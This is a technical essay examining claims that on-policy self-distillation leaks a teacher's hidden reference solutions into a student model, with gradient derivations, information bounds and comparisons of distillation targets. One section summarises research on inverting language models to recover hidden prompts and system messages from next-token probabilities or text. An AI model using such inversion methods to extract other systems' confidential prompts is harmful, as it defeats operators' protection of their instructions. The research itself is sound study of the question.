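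The pull toward the average teacher could also cause visible leakage. In *VISTA* (2026), a Qwen3-8B teacher given a problem and its reference solution explicitly mentioned the reference in 63% of its own responses. If most solutions prompt such remarks, the average teacher makes them too, and a student that approaches the average teacher will learn to make them. The leakage count would then rise throughout training, as it did for Yang and colleagues. The size of this effect in OPSD is uncertain, because the 63% figure is for text the teacher wrote, whereas in OPSD the teacher only scores the student's text. But I think the pull is the simpler explanation for remarks about a "reference solution", because it only requires the student to learn what the loss trains it to do.

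### When deviations accumulate

Deviations that average to zero occur in all training on samples, including ordinary fine-tuning on a text. In fine-tuning, the target is a single token. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that the logit gradient is then the model's prediction minus a vector with a 1 for that token and 0 for the rest. If A and B are equally likely to come next, the deviation has a squared length of 0.5, compared with 0.32 when the target is the teacher's distribution. The extra 0.18 comes from randomly drawing one token from a teacher that has already seen its solution. If zero-mean deviations were harmful in themselves, they should do more harm in fine-tuning on worked solutions than in OPSD. Yet Yang and colleagues, in comparing training methods, mark the risk of leakage as not applicable to fine-tuning.

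They reply that zero-mean perturbations in nonlinear optimization need not cancel, since each step changes where the next one starts. This is true, but it doesn't show that the perturbations add up, let alone that they produce a mapping from $x$ to $r$. In the simplest case they don't add up. Suppose the student sees the question in the example repeatedly, each time with a freshly drawn solution, and adjusts its two logits directly with a step size of 0.01. An algebraic solution raises its probability for A and a geometric one lowers it, but whenever that probability strays from 0.5, the average update moves it back. The random variation and this correction balance when the probability has a standard deviation of about 0.02, and more training does not widen the spread.

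The variance in this model is proportional to the step size. That may matter for Yang and colleagues' comparison, because they trained OPSD with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, following its original implementation, and reinforcement learning with $10^{-6}$. Running OPSD at the lower rate would help show how much of the decline is due to this noise. A real network can also move in many directions that no later example corrects, and noise in those directions could erode its general abilities. Such diffuse damage would be different from learning which solution belongs to which question.

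The deviations can store such pairings only if the same pairs recur in the training data. If a question always appears with its algebraic solution, its deviation points towards A every time, and the average over the training data is no longer zero. Yang and colleagues argue in their appendix that the optimizer keeps changes that encode correlations between $x$ and $r$ because they lower the later loss, but this also depends on repetition for individual pairings.

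Experiments on memorization support this. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more of their training data when an example occurs more often and when the model is larger. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained an image classifier on handwritten digits after replacing 80% of the labels with random wrong ones. A classifier that stores none of the noise can match at most 20% of the training labels. Networks trained with common safeguards such as dropout and weight decay quickly passed 20%, which is possible only by storing some of the wrong labels. A network trained with a method that limited the label information in its weights stayed at 20% and did well on clean images.

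The student also needs enough capacity to store the pairings, which is probably not a serious constraint. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or roughly 29 billion bits for a model with 8 billion parameters. If $r$ contributed 0.531 bits at each of 1,000 positions for all 123,000 questions in Yang and colleagues' training set, the total would be 65 million bits, or about 0.2% of that capacity. This comparison is rough because the estimate comes from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters trained from scratch, and pre-training has already used some of the student's capacity.

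This explanation is weakest where it relies on repetition, since Yang and colleagues' run probably used each question at most once. *CEPO* reports a decline in an even shorter run, whose 50 steps of 32 problems used about half of a set of 3,000 geometry problems. OPSD still lowered the average accuracy of a 2B model from 39.7% to 35.0%, and that of a 4B model from 58.4% to 56.2%. *CEPO* takes this as confirmation of information leakage. But if no problem came up in more than one step, the decline needs another explanation, possibly a harmful average teacher, too high a learning rate or a teacher that changes during training.

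### A frozen or a moving teacher

Yang and colleagues claim that OPSD does not work with either a frozen teacher or one that is updated as the student changes. They state this as an impossibility theorem, the "trilemma", which holds that when teacher and student share parameters, training cannot combine a stable objective, sustained improvement and freedom from leakage.

The decomposition of the loss shows that the objective is stable with a frozen teacher. The student approaches the average of the teacher's predictions, and the average gradient goes to zero. The student's limit is therefore the starting model with solutions in its prompt, averaged over those solutions. This can be considerably better than the starting model without them, so the paper's conclusion that the starting model's quality puts a strict upper bound on the student does not follow. A vanishing gradient also means only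 that the student has learned what it can from the teacher.

If the teacher moves with the student, each update changes the loss in two ways:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{k+1}) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_k) = \Delta_S + \Delta_T$$

$\Delta_S$ is the change in the loss from updating the student with the teacher fixed, and $\Delta_T$ is the change from then updating the teacher. The equation is exact because it only adds and subtracts the same term. The paper states that $\Delta_S$ is never positive, which is true for a small enough step along the full gradient but not for every step on a batch. $\Delta_T$ can be positive or negative, so the loss can rise. This shows that instability is possible, but not that it happens.

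The paper then describes a feedback loop. Deviations push the shared parameters towards features that predict $r$. These features help the teacher use $r$, so its predictions vary more with $r$ and the deviations grow. The argument depends on the claim that the teacher's sensitivity to $r$, which the paper defines as the mutual information gap, never falls from one update to the next. The paper doesn't prove this claim, and a small model is enough to refute it.

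Let the model's log-odds for A be $a$ without a solution, $a + \ln 9$ with the algebraic solution and $a - \ln 9$ with the geometric one. At $a = 0$, these give the probabilities from the example, 0.5 for the student and 0.9 or 0.1 for the teacher. The gradient flows only through the student, so training changes only $a$. If a run of algebraic solutions raises $a$ to 1, the student gives A a probability of 0.73 and the teacher gives it 0.96 or 0.23. The sensitivity then drops from 0.368 to 0.321 nats, and it would drop by the same amount if $a$ fell to $-1$.

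The paper's discussion of its alternative method, RLSD, assumes that the student's predictions approach the teacher's as the student learns to reason. If they did so for every $r$, the sensitivity would go to zero. *VISTA* also found that a teacher's reliance on $r$ can fall instead of growing. As training adapted its teacher to the student, the share of responses that mentioned the reference fell from 63% to 48%. *VISTA* trains the teacher deliberately, however, so the same may not happen in ordinary OPSD.

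The third property, freedom from leakage, requires that deviations not make the parameters drift. The paper concludes that this property fails because the variance of the deviation is positive, but that inference assumes that deviations accumulate, which is what the paper needed to prove. The property also fails in the same way for both kinds of teacher, so it plays no part in the trade-off, leaving a tension between a stable target and continued improvement.

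That tension occurs in practice. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (Guo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions, varying the schedule for copying the student's weights into the teacher.

| Teacher's weights | Score after 100 steps | Score after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Copied every step | Stopped early, answers over 16,000 tokens long | – |
| Copied every 2 steps | 0.225 | – |
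| Copied every 10 steps | 0.669 | – |
| Copied every 50 steps | 0.755 | 0 (collapsed at step 189) |
| Slow moving average of the student | 0.713 | 0.713 |
| Fixed | 0.697 | – |
| Copied only after the student's reward had improved and answer lengths were stable | – | 0.806 |

A teacher that followed the student closely failed, and a fixed teacher did worse than the best of those that were updated. But the last schedule, which updated the teacher only three times, kept improving for 300 steps without collapsing. The trade-off is evidently less strict than an impossibility theorem suggests, at least over this length of training.

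Guo and colleagues explain the collapses without reference to leakage. In their account, a teacher that copies the student too often also copies its mistakes, and nothing is left to correct them. Their loss gives the teacher feedback on the student's answers, though Robert and Qader describe the comparison as one without hidden information. If that description is right, a moving teacher can destabilise training even without $r$.

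Other groups disagree about which teacher is best. *It Takes Two* (2026), which trains models to respect privacy norms, found that using the current student as the teacher caused significant degradation within a few epochs. A slow moving average worked better than either the current student or a fixed teacher. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) likewise found that a frozen teacher becomes outdated and a fast-moving one amplifies noise, and it recommends occasional updates separated by frozen periods. Kim and colleagues, however, got better results in mathematics with a fixed teacher than with a moving one. None of these comparisons measures how much information about $r$ ends up in the weights.

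### Measuring what the weights retain

Information theory has a natural candidate for such a measure. Harutyunyan and colleagues quantify memorization as the mutual information between a network's weights and its training labels, given the inputs. For a student trained on $n$ questions, the counterpart is

$$I(\theta; R_{1:n} \mid X_{1:n})$$

This is how much better someone who knows the questions could guess the hidden information after examining the trained weights. The weights $\theta$ are a random variable because they depend on which $r$ the training data contained and on the randomness of training.

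Harutyunyan and colleagues use a decomposition in which the expected training loss falls by exactly the amount of information the weights hold about the labels. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) puts the consequence simply: pushing the training error below the noise level requires a large amount of such information. The same algebra works for a teacher's distribution. At a fixed position,

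$$\text{average training loss} = I(Y;R \mid X) - I(Y;\theta \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p_T^{\,\theta} \,\|\, p_S)\big]$$

where $Y$ is a token drawn from the teacher shown the training $r$, and $\bar p_T^{\,\theta}$ is the average teacher with each $r$ weighted by its probability given the weights. If the student has not yet trained on the question, $\theta$ is independent of its $r$, the middle term is zero, and this is the earlier theorem again. If it has, the loss can fall below the gap, but only by as much as the weights reveal about $Y$. They reveal $Y$ only through $r$, so a loss $b$ bits below the gap means that the student has retained at least $b$ bits about that $r$. A student that has memorised the pairings in the example has a loss of zero and must therefore hold at least 0.531 bits per question. It actually holds 1 bit, since its weights identify the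 solution exactly.

The quantity also limits what anyone could recover. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that a classifier trained on the noisy digits gets at least 80% of the labels wrong if its weights contain no information about them, and at least 40.5% wrong with 1 bit per example. The same theorem implies that if each question has two equally likely solutions and a student retains 0.1 bits per question, someone examining the student would guess the wrong solution at least 31.6% of the time.

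Computing the measure directly is impractical because it involves the distribution of weights over many possible training runs, but a researcher could estimate a lower bound. They could collect two solutions for each question, pick one at random for the teacher, and later try to tell from the student which one it was. Guessing right for 60% of the questions would show that the student retains at least 0.029 bits per question on average. Because the choice is random, neither the question alone nor the kind of solution common in the dataset would help the researcher guess. Morris and colleagues similarly distinguish "unintended memorization", which is information about a specific dataset, from generalization, which is information about the process that produced the data.

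Like the gap, the measure is zero when $r$ does not vary, as when the same system prompt accompanies every question. To find out whether a student reveals a secret prompt, a researcher would have to treat the prompt as random and train students from teachers given different prompts.

The gap is also not an upper bound on the information the student retains. Harutyunyan and colleagues show that the weights can hold no more information about the labels than the sequence of gradients does, but a single exact gradient can reveal more than the gap. In the example, the deviation for A is −0.4 with one solution and +0.4 with the other, so anyone who knows the average teacher can tell from one noiseless update which solution the teacher saw. That update reveals one bit, while the gap is 0.531 bits. The gap is smaller because it measures only what one token drawn from the teacher would reveal, whereas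 the student trains on the whole distribution.

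## What each kind of target can transmit

Many methods keep only part of the teacher's next-token distribution, which saves memory and computation. A target's width is how much of the distribution it keeps. Narrow targets aren't necessarily safer, even though one token can hold less information than 151,936 probabilities. What remains can still identify $r$, and a one-token target can push the student further towards a particular $r$ than the full distribution does.

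### Six targets and their gradients

The table gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logit for token $u$. Training raises the logit when this gradient is negative. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[u=y]$ is 1 if $u$ is the token $y$ and 0 otherwise. A tilde marks probabilities rescaled to sum to 1 over the $k$ tokens the target keeps.

| Target | Gradient for logit $u$ |
|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | $p_S(u) - p_T(u \mid r)$ |
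| Teacher's top $k$, rescaled | $\tilde p_S(u) - \tilde p_T(u \mid r)$ for the $k$ tokens, 0 for the rest |
| Token $y$ sampled from the teacher | $p_S(u) - \mathbb{1}[u=y]$ |
| Teacher's top-1 token $v_T$ | $p_S(u) - \mathbb{1}[u=v_T]$ |
| Student's top-1 token $v_S$ | $p_T(v_S \mid r)\,\big(p_S(u) - \mathbb{1}[u=v_S]\big)$ |
| Teacher's score at a token $y$ the student sampled | $\ln\frac{p_S(y)}{p_T(y \mid r)}\,\big(\mathbb{1}[u=y] - p_S(u)\big)$ |

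A label is a distribution with all its probability on one token. Training on a token from the teacher is therefore forward KL with this one-token distribution in place of the teacher's, and $r$ affects the update only by influencing which token that is.

With student-anchored targets, the student supplies the token, either its most probable one or one it sampled, and $r$ affects the update only through the probability the teacher gives that token. If the target is the student's most probable token, the teacher's probability must not be rescaled, because rescaling over a single token gives it probability 1 under both models and the loss is always zero. Yang and colleagues write the weight as $p_T/p_S$ instead of $p_T$, which is the same gradient expressed through the student's probability rather than its logarithm.

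According to *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the most widely used form of on-policy distillation scores only the token the student sampled, because comparing full vocabularies at every position takes a lot of computation. The paper notes that its gradient has the same form as the reinforcement learning gradient for a pass/fail reward $R$, which is $-R\,(\mathbb{1}[u=y] - p_S(u))$. In reinforcement learning, $R$ is one number for the whole answer, typically +1 or −1, while in distillation the teacher provides a separate log-ratio for every token.

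### How much information each target can carry

The data-processing inequality limits how much of $r$ can pass through a target. It states that if $B$ depends on $R$ only through $A$, then

$$I(B;R) \le I(A;R)$$

Someone who hears about your friend's call from a third person can't learn more about the coin than they could from the call itself. In distillation, $r$ affects the teacher's distribution, the target comes from that distribution, and the logit gradients come from the target. So, given the question, the text so far and the student, an update carries no more information about $r$ than its target does, and the target carries no more than the full distribution.

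A label is one of 151,936 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary, so it carries at most $\log_2 151{,}936 \approx 17.2$ bits. A token sampled from the teacher carries information about $r$ equal to the mutual information gap. The teacher's top-1 token carries information equal to its entropy over all possible $r$, because $r$ determines the token.

The full distribution has no such limit, because its entries are real numbers. If every solution produces a different distribution, even if the probabilities differ only in the seventh decimal place, the distribution identifies the solution. In practice, numerical precision sets a limit. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, note that Qwen3-8B computes all its logits from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, these numbers hold at most 65,536 bits, and the distribution cannot contain more information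 than that. This is enough to encode about 3,800 tokens, so the prediction at a single position could identify an entire worked solution without exceeding the limit.

The teacher's top 100 tokens, with their probabilities, can carry less information than its full distribution but more than a single sampled token. The identities of the 100 tokens can carry up to about 1,200 bits, and their probabilities can carry another 1,600 bits at 16 bits each. The teacher's score for one token the student chose can carry at most 16 bits.

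A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit per answer, and it reaches that maximum only when the student succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10%, it carries 0.47 bits. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, labels from the teacher could carry up to 17,200 bits. Hübotter and colleagues present this contrast as the reason to use textual feedback, since the student learns from a reward only whether it failed, not where. With that much capacity, the teacher's labels can also carry details of $r$ that the student has no use for.

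These are upper limits, and the actual amounts are usually far lower. No target can carry more information about $r$ than the uncertainty about $r$ that remains once the question is known, and at most positions $r$ probably has little effect on the next token.

### Two numerical comparisons

In the earlier example with two equally likely solutions, the teacher gives token A a probability of 0.9 when shown the algebraic solution and 0.1 when shown the geometric one. The full distribution carries 1 bit about the solution. A token sampled from the teacher carries only 0.531 bits, because the randomness of sampling partly conceals $r$. Taking the teacher's top-1 token removes that randomness and gives A every time with the algebraic solution and B every time with the geometric one, so the top-1 token also carries the full bit.

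The $r$-specific deviation is also larger for the top-1 target. Its mean squared length is 0.5, compared with 0.32 for the full distribution, because the target for A moves between 1 and 0. For a sampled token the total is also 0.5, but part of that is sampling noise.

Now suppose the teacher gives A a probability of 0.9 with the algebraic solution and 0.6 with the geometric one. The top-1 token is A either way, so it reveals nothing about which solution the teacher has. A sampled token carries 0.091 bits, and the full distribution still identifies the solution. The table compares the two cases for a student that gives both tokens a probability of 0.5, with A counted as its top token.

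| Target | Bits about $r$ (0.9 or 0.1) | Deviation (0.9 or 0.1) | Bits about $r$ (0.9 or 0.6) | Deviation (0.9 or 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 1 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Token sampled from the teacher, without the noise of the draw | 0.531 | 0.32 | 0.091 | 0.045 |
| Teacher's top-1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Student's top-1 | 1 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.011 |

So whether a top-1 label reveals more or less than a sampled token depends on whether $r$ changes which token the teacher ranks first.

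A small amount of information per token can add up over an answer, since all positions share the same $r$. Suppose the top token at each of ten positions has probability 0.9 or 0.6, depending on $r$. If the teacher samples a label at each position, someone who sees all ten labels can guess the solution correctly 88% of the time. Top-1 labels at the same positions would still give no information about it.

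But a target that hides $r$ can still change what the student learns. In the 0.9 or 0.6 case, the average teacher gives A a probability of 0.75, while a student trained on top-1 labels learns to give it 1, which is more certain than the teacher was with either solution. Top-1 labels also exaggerate any preference the teacher has under every solution. In the earlier example where every solution makes the teacher prefer "So" to "Wait", the chance of success falls to 40% for a student trained on the top-1 token, compared with 42% for one that matches the full distribution.

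Yang and colleagues use a different measure, leakage bandwidth, which they define as the effective number of tokens through which $r$-specific information enters the gradient. It is widest for the full vocabulary and narrowest for the student's top-1. In their runs, however, the teacher's top-1 produced the most visible leakage. They attribute this to a single token concentrating the information. The deviation accounts for both bandwidth and concentration in one number. In the 0.9 or 0.1 case it is largest for the teacher's top-1 and smallest for the student's, which matches the order they observed. It also predicts a different order at positions where $r$ shifts the probabilities but leaves the top token the same, so their claim that a teacher's top-1 target is maximally sensitive to $r$ isn't true in general.

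### Targets tied to the student's choices

In OPSD, the student chooses its tokens without seeing $r$, so only the teacher's score of those tokens reveals anything about $r$. In the 0.9 or 0.1 case, if the student samples A, the log-ratio is positive with the algebraic solution and negative with the geometric one. The signs are reversed if it samples B. In both cases, someone who knows the student's probabilities and the two possible teachers can use this one number to tell which solution the teacher was given.

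When the target is the student's top-1 token, $r$ affects only the size of the update at each position. The update always raises that token's logit, and raises it more when the teacher gives the token a higher probability. Yang and colleagues conclude that $r$ affects the direction of the gradient for all three targets they test. For the student's top-1, this is true only of the gradient summed over several positions, because $r$ determines how much each position contributes to the sum.

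Scores at sampled tokens can change direction at a single position, and over many samples they transmit as much as the full vocabulary does. The gradient of the full-vocabulary reverse KL is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_u} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = p_S(u)\left[\ln \frac{p_S(u)}{p_T(u \mid r)} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T)\right]$$

Averaging the last row of the table of gradients over tokens drawn from the student gives exactly this expression. For example, with the algebraic solution and a student at 0.5, sampling A gives a gradient of −0.294 for A's logit. Sampling B gives −0.805, because lowering B raises A relative to it. The average is −0.549, the same as the full-vocabulary gradient. Lin and colleagues describe the sampled-token method as a one-sample estimate of the reverse-KL gradient. Each update uses only one token, but the expected update depends on $r$ as much as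 it would with a full-vocabulary loss.

This equality holds when the text up to that position is fixed. The sampled token also affects which text the teacher scores next, and the gradient of a loss defined on whole answers has an extra term for that effect. Hübotter and colleagues found no measurable gain from including this term, so their method leaves it out.

Reverse KL protects some kinds of hidden information because it weights each token by the student's own probability. Suppose $r$ is a four-digit code, counted as one token, and the student gives each of the 10,000 possible codes a probability of 0.0001. The teacher gives the right code a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Under forward KL, the gradient for the right code's logit is about −0.9. Under reverse KL, it is about −0.0011, almost 800 times smaller, because it is scaled by the student's low probability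 for that code.

The student has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sampling the right code in each draw. Otherwise, the score shows only that the sampled code was wrong. On average, a draw gives 0.0015 bits about the code, the same as a pass/fail reward for guessing it. A token sampled from the teacher gives 11.5 bits, and the teacher's top-1 token gives 13.3. Student-anchored targets therefore strongly protect content that the student would hardly ever produce by itself, but they do little to protect a choice between options it already has a reasonable chance of producing, such as whether to begin with algebra or geometry.

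### What truncation removes

Storing or transmitting 151,936 probabilities per position takes a lot of storage or bandwidth, so many methods keep only the teacher's $k$ most likely tokens and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. In the studies that Khanbayov and Kurban review, $k$ is mostly between 10 and 128.

Rescaling preserves the ratios between the retained tokens but discards their total probability. The student's loss therefore doesn't depend on its tail mass, the probability it gives to all other tokens together. Khanbayov and Kurban illustrate this with a vocabulary of twelve tokens, of which the target keeps four. A student that matches the teacher exactly has a tail mass of 0.2. A second student, whose four retained logits are all lower by $\ln 6$, has the same ratios but a tail mass of 0.6. The truncated loss is zero for both students, but the second student's KL divergence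 over the full vocabulary is 0.335 nats.

They also derive exactly what the truncated gradient leaves out. A model computes each logit by multiplying its hidden state by a fixed vector for that token (some models also add a constant). With respect to the student's hidden state $h$, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = \nabla_h \mathcal{L}_{\text{top-}k} + \big(m_T \Delta_T - m_S \Delta_S\big)$$

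where $m_T$ and $m_S$ are the tail masses of teacher and student. Each $\Delta$ is the average of the student's vectors for the retained tokens minus the average for the tail, weighted by the teacher's probabilities in $\Delta_T$ and the student's in $\Delta_S$. Truncated training never computes the term in brackets. The tail mass can still change as a side effect of other updates, but the loss does nothing to bring it back.

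They tested this by distilling Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-1B. The student trained on the top 256 tokens ended with a tail mass of 0.078, compared with 0.047 for a student trained on the full vocabulary and 0.022 for the teacher. Adding the ordinary training loss on the text reduced the difference between the students about fourfold. Truncation had a larger effect in on-policy training with the top 100 tokens, where the student's divergence from the teacher at high-entropy positions was 4.03 nats, compared with 0.59 for the full vocabulary. None of these teachers had hidden information, so the experiments show how truncation affects a student's predictions but don't measure leakage.

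In principle, truncation can block some information about $r$. Suppose the teacher gives its two most likely tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 with one solution, and 0.4 and 0.2 with another. After rescaling, both pairs become 2/3 and 1/3, so a top-2 target doesn't reveal which solution the teacher saw, although the full distribution does.

But if $k$ is large enough, the probabilities of the retained tokens determine all the others. The teacher's logits depend on a hidden state of $d$ numbers. Each ratio between two retained probabilities gives one linear equation for these numbers, and $k$ tokens give $k-1$ independent ratios. Once $k$ reaches $d+1$, there are enough equations to solve for the hidden state and then calculate the probability of every other token. This requires the vectors in the teacher's output layer, and a student that started as a copy of the teacher has them. Khanbayov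 and Kurban confirmed the threshold on seven models with hidden dimensions from 2,048 to 8,192. For Qwen3-8B, the threshold is 4,097 tokens, or 2.7% of the vocabulary.

The values of $k$ in the published studies are 14 to about 500 times smaller than the threshold for their teachers, so those targets do not determine the full distribution. But identifying $r$ takes much less information than reconstructing every probability, and in the 0.9 or 0.1 case, one ratio is enough. The threshold also concerns what someone could calculate from one target, which Khanbayov and Kurban distinguish from what a student learns over many positions.

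Their theorems assume that the teacher selects the retained tokens. If the student selects them, the results apply only as long as the set stays the same. Hübotter and colleagues use the student's top 100 tokens and don't rescale their probabilities. They add a term for the total probability of the remaining tokens, so a change in that total affects their loss. They leave out the individual probabilities of those tokens because, they argue, most of the vocabulary is uninformative at any given time. This is plausible for learning a task, but unlikely tokens can still contain information about the prompt.

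### Recovering hidden prompts from next-token probabilities

Research on language-model inversion provides direct evidence of how much a model's predictions reveal about its prompt. Inversion aims to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the model's outputs, which can be next-token probabilities or text (*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, 2025). A teacher's $r$ is also a hidden prompt, and the targets are the teacher's outputs.

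In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts and compared the model's next-token distributions before and after. The further the word was from the end of the text, the closer the KL divergence came to zero. But the probabilities still differed when compared bit by bit at 16-bit precision. KL divergence gives most weight to likely tokens, and much of the remaining difference was in unlikely ones. For the same reason, a small mutual information gap doesn't guarantee that the full distribution conceals $r$.

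They then trained a second model, the inverter, on data from about 2.3 million instructions to reconstruct a prompt from the probability distribution for the single token that follows it. On new prompts, the inverter recovered 27% of the prompts word for word for Llama 2 7B and 23% for the chat version. An inverter given text written by the chat model instead of its probabilities recovered no prompts exactly, though it often got many of the words right.

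The algebra of truncation implies that 4,097 of Llama 2 7B's 32,000 probabilities contain all the information in the full distribution, but the 2023 inverter performed poorly until it had almost all 32,000. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used about 4,097 probabilities to recover the hidden state, up to a fixed linear transformation, and trained an inverter on the result. With a single position, it did at least as well as a comparable inverter that had the full distribution. The 2023 inverter was therefore unable to extract information that was present in the smaller set.

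The smaller representation also let Nazir and colleagues use many positions at once, which improved recovery considerably. The table shows the share of Llama 2 Chat prompts that their inverters recovered exactly.

| Positions in training | Positions in testing | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24% |
| 16 | 16 | 41% |
| 32 | 32 | 47% |
| 32 | 64 | 51% |

On a separate set of coding prompts, exact recovery reached 60%, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. Some words in a prompt became recoverable only after several tokens of the response, often when the model was about to repeat or paraphrase them.

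Prompts were harder to recover from Llama 3 Instruct, where the best result on the main test set was 33%. Nazir and colleagues suspect that the model's more extensive safety and instruction training is responsible. System messages, which are closer to the hidden instructions in context distillation, were also harder to recover. Without further training, the inverter's guesses scored 34 to 38 out of 100 for word overlap with the true messages, compared with 89 for the prompts in the main test.

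Text alone also reveals more than the 2023 result suggested. In the comparison by Nazir and colleagues, a later text-based inverter recovered 21% of Llama 2 Chat prompts exactly, almost as many as the 2023 inverter recovered from probabilities. *PTP* (2026) trains an inverter from scratch to predict the previous token instead of the next one, using only text that the target model generated. Morris, Zhao and colleagues had proposed that the only foolproof protection is to hide all probabilities and always output the most likely token. That amounts to releasing top-1 labels, which can identify $r$ completely, as in the 0.9 or 0.1 case.

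In these inversion experiments, however, the model given the prompt also wrote the text, so the text could repeat parts of the prompt. In OPSD the student writes the text without access to $r$, so only the teacher's scores can reveal anything about it. On the other hand, an OPSD answer provides targets at up to 1,024 positions instead of 64, and the question is already known. The most important difference is that an inverter learns from about two million examples how a model's probabilities reflect its prompt, while a student only learns to reproduce the probabilities.

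## Experiments that vary the target

Inversion experiments show what someone could infer from a target, but finding out what a student learns from it requires a training run. Yang and colleagues appear to have run the only experiment that both changes the target and tracks leakage. Several other groups have changed the target's width, but they measured accuracy rather than leakage.

### Three targets over 100 steps

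Yang and colleagues compared three training runs: standard OPSD with the full distribution, a version with the teacher's top-1 token, and a version with the student's top-1 token. Over 100 steps, they tracked validation accuracy and counted how often the model referred to information it could not see.

The paper gives no separate settings for this experiment. Its main experiments use Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which accepts images as well as text, and MMFineReason-123K, a set of visual reasoning problems. The set includes only hard problems, which a smaller model failed on all four attempts. The reference solutions come from a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking, and all reach the correct answer.

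Leakage rose in all three runs. It was highest with the teacher's top-1 token, lower with the full distribution and lowest with the student's top-1 token. Accuracy fell after its early peak, and Yang and colleagues report that it fell faster in runs with more leakage. They plot these results as curves and discuss only their order. For scale, OPSD averaged 52.5% over five benchmarks in the paper's main comparison, against 51.5% for the starting model and 53.9% for reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward.

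### What leakage bandwidth predicts

Yang and colleagues explain this order partly by leakage bandwidth, which is widest for the full distribution and narrowest for the student's top-1 token. If bandwidth were the only factor, the full distribution should leak most, so they add concentration on a single token as a second factor.

Because the explanation relies on two factors, it could fit either result. If the full distribution had leaked most, its bandwidth could have explained that. The only firm prediction is that the student's top-1 token leaks least, and it did.

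The paper's definition of bandwidth is also unclear about what is counted. It refers to token positions, but these can't be positions in the text, because all three targets apply at every position. Counting the logits that $r$ affects doesn't give the paper's order either, because the student's top-1 target would then have more bandwidth than the teacher's. With the teacher's top-1 token, $r$ changes the gradient only for tokens that at least one solution would make the teacher rank first, whereas with the student's top-1 token, the teacher's probability multiplies the whole gradient, so $r$ affects every logit.

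The paper also predicts, more broadly, that leakage will occur whenever the teacher's $r$-dependent probabilities affect the direction of the gradient. All three runs meet this condition, so they can't show what happens without it. A fourth run, with a teacher that has no solution in its prompt, would have been a better test.

### What the leakage count may record

The paper does not explain how it identified or counted leakage. Its one printed example is the statistics answer mentioned earlier, where the question is whether a sample mean lies within $1 of the population mean. The model writes that the reference solution's answer is "No". It also writes that "the reference solution uses 9 values" and therefore assumes that the sample has nine prices.

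The model's prompt didn't include a reference solution. The model must have memorized these details, inferred them from the question or made them up, and the paper doesn't compare them with the actual solution. Even if "No" was correct, a random guess between yes and no would be right half the time.

Memory is the least likely source. If the main settings applied, the run probably used each question at most once. The student wrote eight answers to each question, and the teacher scored them all with the same solution, but in on-policy training the student writes its answers before the update that uses them. So when it answered a question, whether from the training or the validation set, it had not yet trained on that question's solution. Remembering individual solutions could raise the count only if Yang and colleagues went back to questions from earlier steps.

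The simpler explanation is still a habit of the average teacher, and the phrase probably comes from the prompt. Zhao and colleagues, who developed this method, introduce every solution in the teacher's prompt with "Here is a reference solution". These words are the same for every question, so repeating them reveals nothing about what a particular solution contained.

Yang and colleagues describe this kind of transfer in their appendix. If the teacher favours a phrase such as "according to the hint", they write, OPSD pushes the student to use it too, even when it contributes nothing to the reasoning. The hard training problems may have encouraged such remarks. Students often get these problems wrong, so the teacher often scores an answer that conflicts with the solution in its prompt, and "But wait, the reference solution says" is then a natural way to continue.

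A shared habit could also produce most of the observed order. Suppose the text so far ends with "But wait, the". The teacher gives "reference" a probability of 0.6 and "answer" 0.4, whichever solution it has. The student gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The $r$-specific deviation is therefore zero, but the three targets have very different effects. As before, a negative gradient raises the logit.

| Target | Gradient for the logit of "reference" | Probability of "reference" the student is heading for |
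|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | −0.59 | 0.6 |
| Teacher's top-1 | −0.99 | 1 |
| Student's top-1 | +0.004 | 0 |

Training on the teacher's top-1 target teaches the remark most strongly, and training on the student's top-1 target does not teach it at all. So the observed order doesn't show that the count measures information about individual solutions. This example depends on the remark starting with the teacher's most likely token. If the teacher gave "reference" a probability of only 0.4, its top-1 token would be "answer", and training on that token would suppress the remark.

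The rise in leakage with the student's top-1 token is harder to explain. This target only raises the token that the student already ranks first, and a model that has never seen a reference solution would rarely rank a remark about one first. Training at some positions may have changed the predictions at others, since all positions share the same weights, or the count may have included phrases the model already used. Information about particular solutions doesn't explain the rise any better, because it can't directly introduce a new phrase through this target.

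Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) show in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* that a teacher's general habits can change how often a student uses a word. They trained Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode, in which it answers without a long chain of reasoning. Before training, 31.6% of its answers contained the word "wait". The share rose to 47.0% with a teacher in thinking mode and fell to 18.2% with a teacher in non-thinking mode. Both teachers had solutions from the same dataset, so the solutions can't account for the difference.

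Answer length could also affect the count, because longer answers have more room for remarks about a reference. Li, Xue and colleagues found that OPSD with teacher and student both in non-thinking mode increased average answer length from 5,510 tokens to 13,634 across three Qwen3 models. If Yang and colleagues counted every remark, rather than every answer with at least one, longer answers alone could have raised their figures.

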